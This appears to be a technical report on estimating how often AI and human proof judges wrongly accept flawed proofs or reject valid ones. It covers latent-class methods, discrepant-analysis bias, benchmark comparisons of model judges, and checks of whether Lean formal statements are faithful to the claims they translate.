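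For proofs, the procedure would start with a guess at the probability that each proof is valid, perhaps based on the majority opinion. It would then estimate each checker's error rates as if those probabilities were correct, use the error rates to update the probabilities, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the best-fitting values.

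The method needs at least as many independent observations as unknowns. With one verifier and one expert, there are five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each checker. The data are four counts (both accept, both reject, and two kinds of disagreement), only three of which are free to vary because the total is fixed. Many different sets of error rates therefore fit the data equally well.

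Hui and Walter solve this by using two populations with different base rates. If the error rates are the same in both, the second population adds three observations but only one unknown. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give the counts for other designs:

| Checkers | Populations | Unknowns | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
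| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Even with enough observations, there is a second solution in which "valid" and "flawed" are swapped and good checkers appear terrible. Researchers exclude it by assuming that the checkers do better than chance.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. Among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only missed infections, not false positives, and the confirmed patients came from the same sanatorium study as one of the two populations.

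Finding two suitable populations of proofs is harder. Textbook exercises and open problems have very different base rates, but a verifier probably makes more mistakes on the open problems. Proofs of the same problems by a strong and a weak model would be better, although the strong model's errors may be harder to spot.

### How shared mistakes break these methods

The assumption of conditional independence is the more serious problem. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less likely to hold for two readers of the same proof, because both can find the same false step convincing.

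Suppose the verifier and experts from the earlier examples judge proofs from two populations, one in which 50% of proofs are valid and one in which 20% are. Suppose also that the team has enough proofs to ignore sampling error.

| | True value | Estimate if mistakes are unrelated | Estimate if the experts miss every flawed proof the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's false-acceptance rate | 5% | 5% | about 0% |
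| Verifier's false-rejection rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Flawed proofs the experts pass | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Valid proofs the experts fail | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Base rate, first population | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| Base rate, second population | 20% | 20% | 24% |

In the last column, the model counts shared mistakes as correct acceptances of valid proofs. It fits the data almost perfectly because it has six unknowns and only six observations, so the close fit doesn't test its assumptions.

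Adding a third checker doesn't solve this. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who read chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. Under the model, the second radiologist missed an estimated 36% of the abnormal cases, and the others missed 24% and 25%. The second may have been less accurate, or the other two may have made the same mistakes and so confirmed each other. Four checkers leave six degrees of freedom for testing the model's fit, but Walter and Irwig warn that the test may miss a real problem.

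Repeated reviews by the same model make a particularly poor set of checkers. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked each of seven open-weight language models to judge ten times whether a response agreed with a reference answer. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The standard latent-class model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset, and none of its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the value calculated from human labels.

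Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between ratings of the same item. On the balanced part of the benchmark, this raised the coverage of the intervals for the false-acceptance rate to 90%. The correction generally requires at least five ratings per item, and it cannot work if a model gives the same verdict every time. It may also do worse on proofs, because checking a proof is harder than comparing a response with a reference answer.

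Using different models helps less than it might seem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models together gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if shared mistakes can take any form, verdicts alone are consistent with any base rate from 0% to 100%. This is because the checkers might produce the same pattern of verdicts on valid proofs as on flawed ones. Assuming that valid proofs get at least as many acceptances as flawed ones doesn't help, because the two patterns could still be identical.

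Outside evidence about a verifier's accuracy does help narrow down the base rate, the share of claims that are valid. Chen and colleagues show that if a verifier accepts at least a share a of valid claims and rejects at least a share b of flawed ones, the base rate lies between (A + b − 1) / b and A / a, where A is the share of all claims it accepts. For a = b = 90% and A = 50%, the range is 44% to 56%. But finding a and b takes trusted labels, which the latent-class methods were meant to avoid.

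### Why re-examining only the disagreements is biased

A cheaper way to improve the labels is to recheck the proofs on which the verifier and the experts disagree. Medical laboratories have used the same approach, called discrepant analysis. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) describes how laboratories retest specimens that are positive on a new test but negative on the reference test, and reclassify some of the patients as infected.

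Rechecking only the proofs on which the verifier and the experts disagree can lower the verifier's measured error count but never raise it, because proofs that both got wrong are not rechecked. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that this method, called discrepant analysis, usually makes a test look better than it is.

Even settling each disagreement by coin toss would make the verifier look more accurate. In the first example, the verifier and the experts disagree on 32 + 72 = 104 proofs. About half of the tosses would favour the verifier, leaving about 16 apparent false acceptances and 36 apparent false rejections. The table shows the resulting error rates and those from a second look that is always right.

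| | Unrelated mistakes: false acceptance | Unrelated mistakes: false rejection | Shared mistakes: false acceptance | Shared mistakes: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Original labels | 7.0% | 13.3% | 2.1% | 9.2% |
| Coin toss | 3.3% | 6.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Perfect second look | 4.5% | 4.9% | 0% | 4.7% |

When the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's, a perfect second look gives nearly the right answer. If they make the same mistakes, the second look makes the estimate worse. It gives a false-acceptance rate of zero, because the experts also passed all 25 flawed proofs that the verifier accepted.

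### A model as the adjudicator

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) used a model to examine disagreements. Three inexpensive open-weight models judged 1,000 proofs of 30 Olympiad-style problems using reference solutions, and a proof was accepted only if all three passed it. A pass meant at least 6 points out of 7.

The rule's verdict differed from the human graders' on 121 proofs. It accepted 45 of the 659 proofs the graders had failed (6.8%) and rejected 76 of the 341 they had passed (22.3%). GPT-5.5 then regraded a random sample of these proofs, 25 of the 45 accepted and 15 of the 76 rejected, without seeing the earlier grades.

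| | Regraded | GPT-5.5 agreed with the human | GPT-5.5 agreed with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule accepted, human failed | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Rule rejected, human passed | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 18 |

Grayzel concludes that GPT-5.5's judgments don't vindicate the three models, but also that the disagreements are not mostly clear-cut mistakes by those models. The paper says GPT-5.5 supported the human slightly more often in both groups, but the paper's counts show this only for the first. It also cautions that a human's label isn't ambiguous just because a model disagrees with it, and calls the results indicative.

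These cautions are sensible, because 22 out of 40 is close to chance (Wilson interval 40% to 69%). Grayzel did not change any labels, but if GPT-5.5's verdicts had replaced the human ones in the same proportions across all 121 disagreements, the apparent false-acceptance rate would have fallen from 6.8% to 4.0% and the false-rejection rate from 22.3% to 11.1%. Deciding each disagreement by coin flip would have lowered them to 3.3% and 11.7%.

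Using GPT-5.5 also doesn't settle how strict the standard should be. It often accepted the broad argument, and its conclusion then depended on one technical question, such as whether an Olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proof. The organisers need to answer that question in the grading rules.

The scoring scale caused some of the disagreements. The models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, while the human graders could give any whole number. Of the 45 proofs that the rule accepted and the humans failed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5. A model that rated such a proof as mostly right had to give it a 1 or a 6, and a 6 was a pass. GPT-5.5 used the same scale. Even when it also failed one of these proofs, its score of 0 or 1 was on average 2.9 points away from the human score.

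GPT-5.5 is also not clearly independent of the models it was checking. It is another language model working from the same prompt, so when it agrees with them, they may all have made the same mistake.

Nobody regraded the other 879 proofs, of which the rule and the humans both passed 265 and both failed 614. Experts could estimate how many errors were missed by regrading a random sample from each of these groups along with the disagreements, without knowing which group a proof came from. The four combinations of verdict and original grade are the strata, and each regraded proof is weighted by the number of proofs it represents. If the experts regraded 100 of the 265 proofs that both had passed and found five flawed, each would represent 2.65 proofs, which adds about 13 false acceptances. If all the other labels stayed the same, the false-acceptance rate would rise from 6.8% to 8.7%.

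The same method recovers the errors that a perfect second look missed in the shared-mistakes example. About 490 proofs in that example passed both the verifier and the experts, and 25 of them are flawed. A careful regrade of 100 of these proofs would find about five flawed ones, which brings the estimated false-acceptance rate back to roughly 5%. This estimate is still imprecise. The exact interval for five out of 100 is 1.6% to 11.3%, so the false-acceptance rate could be from about 2% to 10%.

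## What measurements of proof judges have found

Researchers have compared judges with expert panels on thousands of proofs and found false-acceptance rates from below 10% to 75%. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b accepted 61% of flawed proofs in one study and 14% in another, which used different proofs and combined twelve reviews of each. The rates therefore depend on the choice of proofs, the pass mark, the prompt and the material the judge could consult, as well as on the quality of the judge.

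### University-level proofs

*QEDBench* has 272 proof problems from ten university subjects. Five models attempted every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs, which seven models judged. A panel of 48 people with at least PhD-level coursework graded problems in the fields they publish in. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled disagreements. The scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, with a pass mark of 0.9. A proof with a small oversight could get 0.9, while one with an isolated mathematical error got 0.75 and failed. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

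| Judge | Proofs accepted | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 8.7% | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 17.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2.5% | 26.8% |

The paper gives the first two columns and DeepSeek-V3's false-rejection rate, and the other figures follow by subtraction. For example, Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8% of the flawed proofs, which make up 32.3% of the total. That is 24.2% of all proofs, so the rest of the proofs it accepted, 66.0% of the total, were valid. Since 67.7% of all proofs were valid, it rejected about 2.5% of the valid ones.

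The paper describes DeepSeek-V3 as the judge best aligned with the experts on strictness, because its acceptance rate is closest to theirs. The rates are close mostly because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly offset each other. It wrongly accepted 12.8% of all proofs and wrongly rejected 8.3%, so it disagreed with the experts on about one proof in five.

Some of these disagreements are probably about grading standards. Under the written rules, the experts were supposed to grade for correctness and allow steps that a specialist would find trivial. In practice, they often took off 0.5 to 0.75 points when a model used an advanced theorem to skip the core of the argument. A judge that followed the written rules could have accepted such a proof and been marked as making a false acceptance. The paper doesn't give a count of these cases.

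The judges also scored proofs higher than the experts did in some fields and lower in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher than the experts' on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4's were 0.15 lower and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 lower. The paper suggests that judges reward combinatorial arguments that only look rigorous, and penalise complex analysis proofs for leaving out routine steps that experts are happy to skip.

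A simpler possible explanation is that the fields differ in their share of valid proofs. The models wrote mostly valid proofs in complex analysis and many flawed ones in combinatorics, so a judge with the same error rates in both fields would still look harsh in the first and lenient in the second. With DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates, a judge would accept 54% of proofs in a field where 30% are valid, which is 24 points too high, and 85% in a field where 95% are valid, which is 10 points too low. Measuring error rates separately for each field would show whether the judges' standards change.

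The version of *QEDBench* presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning also tests other explanations for the leniency. Judges showed the same pattern when asked for a simple pass or fail, and they hardly favoured proofs by models from their own family. That second result doesn't rule out the possibility that GPT-5.2 Pro, which drafted the marking rubrics before the experts revised them, can apply them more easily than other judges can.

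### Proofs that are hard to judge

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven judges on 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from errors that a small correction would fix. The judges saw only the problem and the proof. The table converts the judges' results to error rates, and its last column gives the share of flawed proofs that each judge rejected for the right reason.

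| Judge | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Balanced accuracy | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-high | 26.2% | 21.6% | 76.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 26.7% | 21.1% | 76.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 74.4% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 74.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 66.0% | 50.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.9% | 19.2% | 72.0% | 50.3% |
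| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 44.8% | 8.5% | 73.4% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% | 71.5% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 67.0% | 32.0% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 61.3% | 4.8% | 67.0% | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 67.2% | 35.0% |

The identical error rates for gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2-Preview-35B may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

The judges' false-acceptance rates span 36 points, but their balanced accuracy spans only 10, so much of the difference between them is in strictness. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts nearly everything, including most of the flawed proofs, while GPT-5.5-xhigh catches far more errors but rejects about one valid proof in five. Strictness doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 does worse than GLM-5.2, which accepts fewer flawed proofs and also rejects fewer valid ones.

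These rates describe hard cases, because the proofs were filtered before the experts saw them. Intern-S2-Preview-35B reviewed each proof several times, and Kong and colleagues removed those that were trivial for it to judge and kept plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. Most judges would probably make fewer mistakes on an ordinary mix of proofs, which includes many that are obviously right or wrong. The rates are not a firm upper limit, though, because the filter may also have removed flawed proofs that Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted every time, and other judges would wrongly accept some of those too.

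#### Rejecting a proof for the right reason

A judge can reject a flawed proof because of an error that isn't there. To detect this, Kong and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b compare each judge's explanation with the experts' notes. Its assessments matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, 55.1% for a reason that matched the notes and 18.2% for one that didn't.

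The 18 rejections are still useful to someone who only wants to filter out bad proofs, but some of them look like luck. GPT-5.5-xhigh also rejected 21.1% of the valid proofs, always because of mistaken or trivial objections. If it raised such objections just as often against flawed proofs, whether or not it had found the real error, they would explain about 9 of the 18. Claude Opus 4.8, which rarely rejects valid proofs, lost only 2.9 points under the stricter test. Some of the other mismatches could be real errors that the experts missed, although this is less likely because they read every proof to the end.

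Kong and colleagues also looked at why GPT-5.5-xhigh made mistakes. In 94 of the 95 valid proofs it rejected, it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted, 99 contained faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument. Among 91 proofs of doctoral-level problems, it misjudged 46.7% of the valid ones.

Models that wrote better proofs on those doctoral-level problems were better at rejecting flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to be worse at accepting valid ones (−0.49). Skill at writing proofs is therefore a poor predictor of which model will be the best judge.

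#### A judge trained on expert labels

Training on expert labels helped. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, then tested it on 94 other proofs. With one review per proof, the model accepted 23.0% of the flawed proofs and rejected 18.6% of the valid ones. When a proof had to pass all eight of its reviews to be accepted, those rates were 15.0% and 20.6%. GPT-5.5-xhigh's rates on the same proofs were 20.0% and 36.8%.

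The published percentages are consistent with 34 valid proofs and 60 flawed ones. If those counts are right, the trained verifier accepted 9 of the 60 flawed proofs, and the Wilson interval for its false-acceptance rate is 8% to 26%, which includes GPT-5.5-xhigh's rate. The trained verifier also had eight chances to find an error, while GPT-5.5-xhigh's figures are averages of single reviews.

### What the prompt changes

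Naik and colleagues compared six models on three collections of Olympiad-level proofs, without giving the models reference solutions or marking schemes. The models' balanced accuracy, averaged over three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A strict prompt that asked for a step-by-step check lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on valid and flawed proofs, so the model's two error rates must have risen by a combined 54.6 points. The strict prompt brought most models' false-acceptance rates close to zero, so nearly all of this increase probably came from rejecting valid proofs, which would mean GPT-5.2 rejected more than half of them.

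The QEDBench team concluded that better instructions would bring diminishing returns, which appears to conflict with Naik and colleagues' results, but the two groups changed different things. Naik and colleagues' prompts changed how the judge looked for errors and how readily it rejected a proof. The QEDBench team changed which methods a proof could use, by giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised advanced theorems. The correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts graded only under the more permissive rubric, so a judge that obeyed the stricter one should have agreed with them less. The small change therefore suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro largely ignored the new restriction, not that other instructions would have no effect.

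The smaller models did worse than the frontier models mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their false-acceptance rates were 13.3 points higher on average, while the average difference in false-rejection rates was only 1.1 points. In one example, gpt-oss-120b repeated an invalid step from the proof and agreed with it. In another, it noticed a missing justification, supplied one itself and accepted the proof. One of the prompts that Naik and colleagues developed makes use of this tendency to fill gaps by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairs.

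Their final system reviews each proof twelve times with eight different prompts and accepts it if at least eight reviews do. On a collection of 1,000 proofs, the system with gpt-oss-120b accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the valid ones. The team tuned the prompts on 200 of those proofs, so the error rates on new proofs may be somewhat higher. Varied prompts worked better than twelve reviews with the best single prompt, probably because repeated reviews with the same prompt tend to make the same mistakes.

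The paper gives GPT-5.2's false-acceptance rate as 5%, but describes the 14% rate as "well below" it. One of the figures or the comparison must be wrong, so the 5% is hard to rely on.

### Good averages from unreliable grades

A grader can rank models well while making large errors on individual proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built an automatic grader for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 Olympiad-style problems. The grader uses Gemini 2.5 Pro and receives a reference solution and grading guidelines. Human experts and the grader both scored 840 solutions by 14 models. The models' average scores from the experts and the grader had a correlation of 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones.

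These correlations say little about single proofs, because averaging over 30 problems removes most of the noise. If s is the standard deviation of the models' true averages and e is the standard deviation of the grader's errors in those averages, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²).

On the basic problems, the experts' average scores for the 14 models have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points out of 7, so a correlation of 0.96 corresponds to a typical error (e) of about 0.5 points in the grader's average for each model. If the grader's errors on different proofs are independent, the typical error on a single proof is √30 times as large, or about 2.6 points. It would be smaller if the grader consistently favoured some models, but the correlation alone can't rule out errors of this size. A constant bias also wouldn't lower the correlation, so a grader that added one point to every expert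 score would have a correlation of 1.

When Luong and colleagues compared the grades one solution at a time, the most common confusion was between "incorrect" and "partial" solutions, which does not affect a pass-or-fail verdict because both fail. They also found that the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct but unconventional solutions, and they recommend using it alongside human graders.

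*Hyperagents* (2026) tested the same grader and gives some counts for proofs closer to the pass mark. The grader marked 91.67% of the fully correct proofs as fully correct, a false-rejection rate of 8.3%. It also marked 98 "almost correct" proofs as fully correct, which are false acceptances only if a proof must be fully correct to pass. A replacement grader, which an AI system developed automatically, marked 70 almost correct proofs as fully correct, but its false-rejection rate was about 14%.

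Luong and colleagues also released IMO-GradingBench, the collection of 1,000 graded solutions on which Naik and colleagues tested their system. Without a reference solution, the best model, o3, put 54.0% of the solutions in the correct category out of four, and Gemini 2.5 Pro put 44.3%. Random guessing would get about 25%. The 46% that o3 got wrong includes confusion between "incorrect" and "partial", so it is not a pass-or-fail error rate.

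*RefGrader* (2025) found a similar pattern on two other collections. In a single review, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give too many points to solutions that deserved 0 to 4, but its grades were more accurate for those that deserved 5 or more. Most errors on the weakest solutions were only a few points, so many of these solutions would still fail at a pass mark of 6 or 7. This fits the paper's abstract, which reports that the model reliably flags incorrect solutions but has trouble assigning partial credit.

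Checking a short answer is much easier than checking a proof. Luong and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare final answers with the known ones, and it accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones. Those rates don't show that the same model can check proofs.

### Planted errors and errors found by readers

Judges can also be tested on solutions with planted errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should each reduce the score by a certain number of points. Two annotators graded the 48 altered solutions, which form the human-made part of Trojan-Bench. Their scores were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point of each other for 85%.

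Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.76. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades that well. The study measures agreement on scores from 0 to 7, so it doesn't give a false-acceptance rate.

Two features of Trojan-Bench limit how far its results apply elsewhere. First, its 48 solutions cover only six problems, with eight solutions to each, so they provide much less information than 48 unrelated solutions would. If the intraclass correlation were 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 15 unrelated solutions. Second, the flawed solutions are altered copies of the reference solution. In the tests that give the judge this reference, it can find some errors by comparing the two texts, which it couldn't do with a proof that uses a different approach.

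*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used errors that people had found in real research. One of its collections has 100 papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. Another has 16 AI attempts at research problems, with 24 errors taken from expert referees' reports.

One tested method has a language model rewrite a proof as a series of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, and a final model call determines which objections matter. The method repeats the whole process several times and accepts the proof only if no run finds a serious error.

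With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, the modular method and an ordinary judge both found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. This dataset contains 200 model-written proofs of 80 competition problems, with every proof step labeled. On the research papers, which are longer, the modular method found clearly more of the known errors than the ordinary judge did.

A judge that misses 10% of wrong steps doesn't necessarily accept 10% of flawed proofs. A proof may have several wrong steps, and finding one is enough to reject it. A judge can also reject a flawed proof because it mistakes a correct step for a wrong one.

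The collection of research papers can't be used to measure a false-rejection rate, because every paper in it has a known error. A judge's objections that don't match a known error may still point to real errors that nobody has reported, so Barkallah and colleagues treat the number of unmatched objections as an upper bound on false alarms. Somebody has already noticed the known errors, so they may be easier to find than those still in the literature.

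The collection based on referees' reports is too small for precise comparisons. A verifier that found 12 of the collection's 24 errors would have a Wilson interval of 31% to 69%, even if all the errors were independent.

### Where the differences come from

The table compares the studies that give error rates or something close to them. It includes Grayzel's rule for combining three inexpensive models.

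| Study | Proofs | Help given to the judge | Pass mark | Judge | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *QEDBench* | University level | Rubric for each problem | 0.9 out of 1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 8.7% |
| *QEDBench* | University level | Rubric for each problem | 0.9 out of 1 | Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 2.5% |
| Kong and colleagues | University level, selected as hard to judge | None | No fatal error | GPT-5.5-xhigh | 26.7% | 21.1% |
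| Kong and colleagues | University level, selected as hard to judge | None | No fatal error | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |
| Naik and colleagues | Olympiad level | None | 7 out of 7 | gpt-oss-120b, twelve reviews | 14% | 14% |
| Grayzel | Olympiad style | Reference solution | 6 out of 7 | Three models, all must accept | 6.8% | 22.3% |
| *Hyperagents* | Olympiad level | Reference solution and guidelines | 7 out of 7 | Luong and colleagues' grader | 98 almost correct proofs accepted | 8.3% |
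| Barkallah and colleagues | Competition level (Hard2Verify) | None | No wrong step | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | About 10% of wrong steps missed | Not comparable |

Judges can be compared directly only if they graded the same proofs under the same conditions. GPT-5.5-xhigh and Claude Opus 4.8 differ mainly in strictness, since their balanced accuracies (76% and 67%) are much closer than their false-acceptance rates. In *QEDBench*, GPT-5.2 Pro is stricter than Llama 4 Maverick and more accurate overall, with a balanced accuracy of about 77% against 61%.

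When gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.5-xhigh both judged Kong and colleagues' proofs, gpt-oss-120b accepted more than twice as many of the flawed ones. Its lower rate in Naik and colleagues' study comes from some combination of different proofs, better prompts and repeated reviews, so the table does not show that gpt-oss-120b is the better judge.

A proof judge's false-acceptance rate depends on what share of the flawed proofs are almost correct. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of almost correct proofs and 5% of other flawed proofs. Its false-acceptance rate is 16.7% if a third of the flawed proofs are almost correct and 8.5% if a tenth are. IMO-GradingBench has roughly equal numbers of correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect solutions, so with a pass mark of 7, about a third of the failing solutions are almost correct. The share could easily be smaller in a model's ordinary output on very hard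 problems. A study should therefore report the false-acceptance rate separately for each expert score.

**Pass marks.** A stricter pass mark turns some correct acceptances into false ones, as with the 98 almost correct proofs in *Hyperagents*. Naik and colleagues found that also counting proofs with 6 points as correct changed most models' balanced accuracy. The wording of the pass rule also matters. Kong and colleagues' experts could pass a proof with a slip that a small correction would fix, while *QEDBench* fails any proof with a mathematical error, however isolated.

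**Reference solutions.** The judges with the lowest false-acceptance rate in the table had a reference solution, but they also graded easier proofs than those in the university-level studies and had to agree unanimously, so their rate doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. Luong and colleagues' results don't isolate it either, because their grader had a reference solution and was scored on averages, while the models tested on IMO-GradingBench had no reference and were scored on single proofs. The clearest evidence is Ma and colleagues' experiment, in which a reference solution and a marking scheme brought the same grader's scores much closer to the experts'. Ospanov and colleagues also test models on the same solutions with and without this material, so its effect can be measured.

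## Machine-checked proofs and the errors that remain

Most of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted in Kong and colleagues' study contained faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument. Proof assistants such as Lean are built to catch both, because the kernel checks every inference. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaborative formalization, describes the kernel as the smallest and most trusted part of Lean. Because of the kernel's check, most bugs elsewhere in Lean and mistakes by the AI that wrote the proof don't lead Lean to accept a flawed proof.

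If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. This guarantee is narrow, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, because it doesn't cover statement fidelity. Each remaining source of error needs its own measurement:

| Source of error | Effect | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement differs from the informal claim | Wrong acceptance or wrong rejection | Experts compare the two statements without seeing the system's verdict |
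| The proof uses an added axiom or an unfinished placeholder | Wrong acceptance | An automatic audit lists every axiom the proof depends on |
| The kernel has a bug | Wrong acceptance | A second, independently written checker re-runs the proof |
| Translation or proof search fails on a true claim | Wrong rejection | The team runs the system on claims known to be valid |

A Lean proof also doesn't show that a prose proof published with it is correct. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of research problems stated in Lean, reports that OpenAI proved the collection's formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem with only technical adaptations. Anders Hansen's team found a mismatch between the Lean proof and OpenAI's paper. Both reports can be true, because a paper can argue for a correct theorem differently from the Lean proof, or even wrongly.

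### Comparing the formal statement with the claim

A small mistake can make a formal statement vacuous. One definition in Formal Conjectures was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial also has a coefficient of zero for every power above its degree, and zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Any theorem about all such polynomials would have been true automatically, and the kernel would have accepted a proof of it.

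The experts who compare the statements need to know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. They should also record how the statements differ, if they do. If the formal statement is weaker than the claim, a system can prove it without proving the claim. If the formal statement is false, no system can prove it, even when the claim is true.

A random sample may contain few mistranslations, so the team should also plant some. It can edit faithful statements by deleting a hypothesis, swapping "for all" with "there exists", or replacing the integers with the natural numbers. It should report results for planted and natural errors separately. The team can find natural errors by comparing the old and corrected versions of statements in Formal Conjectures, although a model may have seen both in training.

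A Lean proof can be finished without anyone making this comparison. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's catalogue of Lean formalizations for its October manuscripts lists its review status as unchecked.

### The FaithSieve audit

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the first error in a prose proof. The system breaks the proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones into Lean and tries to prove or refute them. A language model checks whether the formal statement matches the original step before the system uses the Lean result.

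Two experts labeled 135 formal statements from records of earlier runs without seeing the check's verdicts. They resolved their disagreements before comparing their labels with those verdicts.

| Expert label | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 105 | 10 | 115 |
| Unfaithful | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 118 | 17 | 135 |

The check accepted 118 statements, of which 105 were faithful, a precision of 89%. It rejected 10 of the 115 faithful statements, a false-rejection rate of 8.7%. But it accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful statements, a false-acceptance rate of 65% (exact 95% interval about 41% to 85%).

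Precision is high mainly because 85% of the statements were faithful. Accepting all 135 would have given 85% precision, so the check added only four percentage points. If half the statements had been unfaithful, about 42% of the accepted statements would have been unfaithful at the same error rates.

The check agreed with the experts on 112 of the 135 statements (83%), slightly fewer than the 115 it would have matched by accepting every statement. Cohen's kappa is 0.28, yet Wang and colleagues conclude that the check "substantially agrees with human judgments". The check is somewhat informative, because it rejected 35% of the unfaithful statements and only 9% of the faithful ones.

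The 13 wrong acceptances fall into three overlapping groups:

- **Added or stronger assumptions (5).** The Lean theorem assumes something that the original step doesn't provide.
- **Vacuous or trivial statements (6).** The Lean theorem is true for reasons unrelated to the original step.
- **Weakened conclusions (5).** The Lean theorem establishes less than the original step claims.

All three mistranslations tend to make a statement easier to prove, so they are the most likely to result in a Lean proof of a flawed step.

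The scoring formula may explain why the check misses added assumptions. Its overall score is

√(P × C) × H,

where P measures how well the Lean statement preserves the original premises, C does the same for the conclusion, and H is a broader judgment of meaning. P is an average over the premises of the original step. An extra premise in the Lean version has no counterpart in that list, so P can still be 1, and only H is left to catch the problem. A second average, over the premises of the Lean statement, would detect it directly.

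The false-acceptance rate is also much higher than in Mei and Douglas's tests, where GPT-5.5 alone accepted between 9% and 13% of incorrect Lean statements. One possible reason is that FaithSieve revises a statement after a rejection and checks it again, so the recorded statements may include drift that earlier checks missed. Repeated checking also gives an unfaithful translation several chances to pass. If three successive versions were all unfaithful and the check judged each independently, at least one would pass 96% of the time. In practice, each revision uses the check's feedback, so later versions may be better.

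Twenty unfaithful statements are too few for a precise estimate. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side would take roughly 88. At the audit's rate of 15%, a random sample would need almost 600 statements to include that many, so planting mistranslations is worth the effort.

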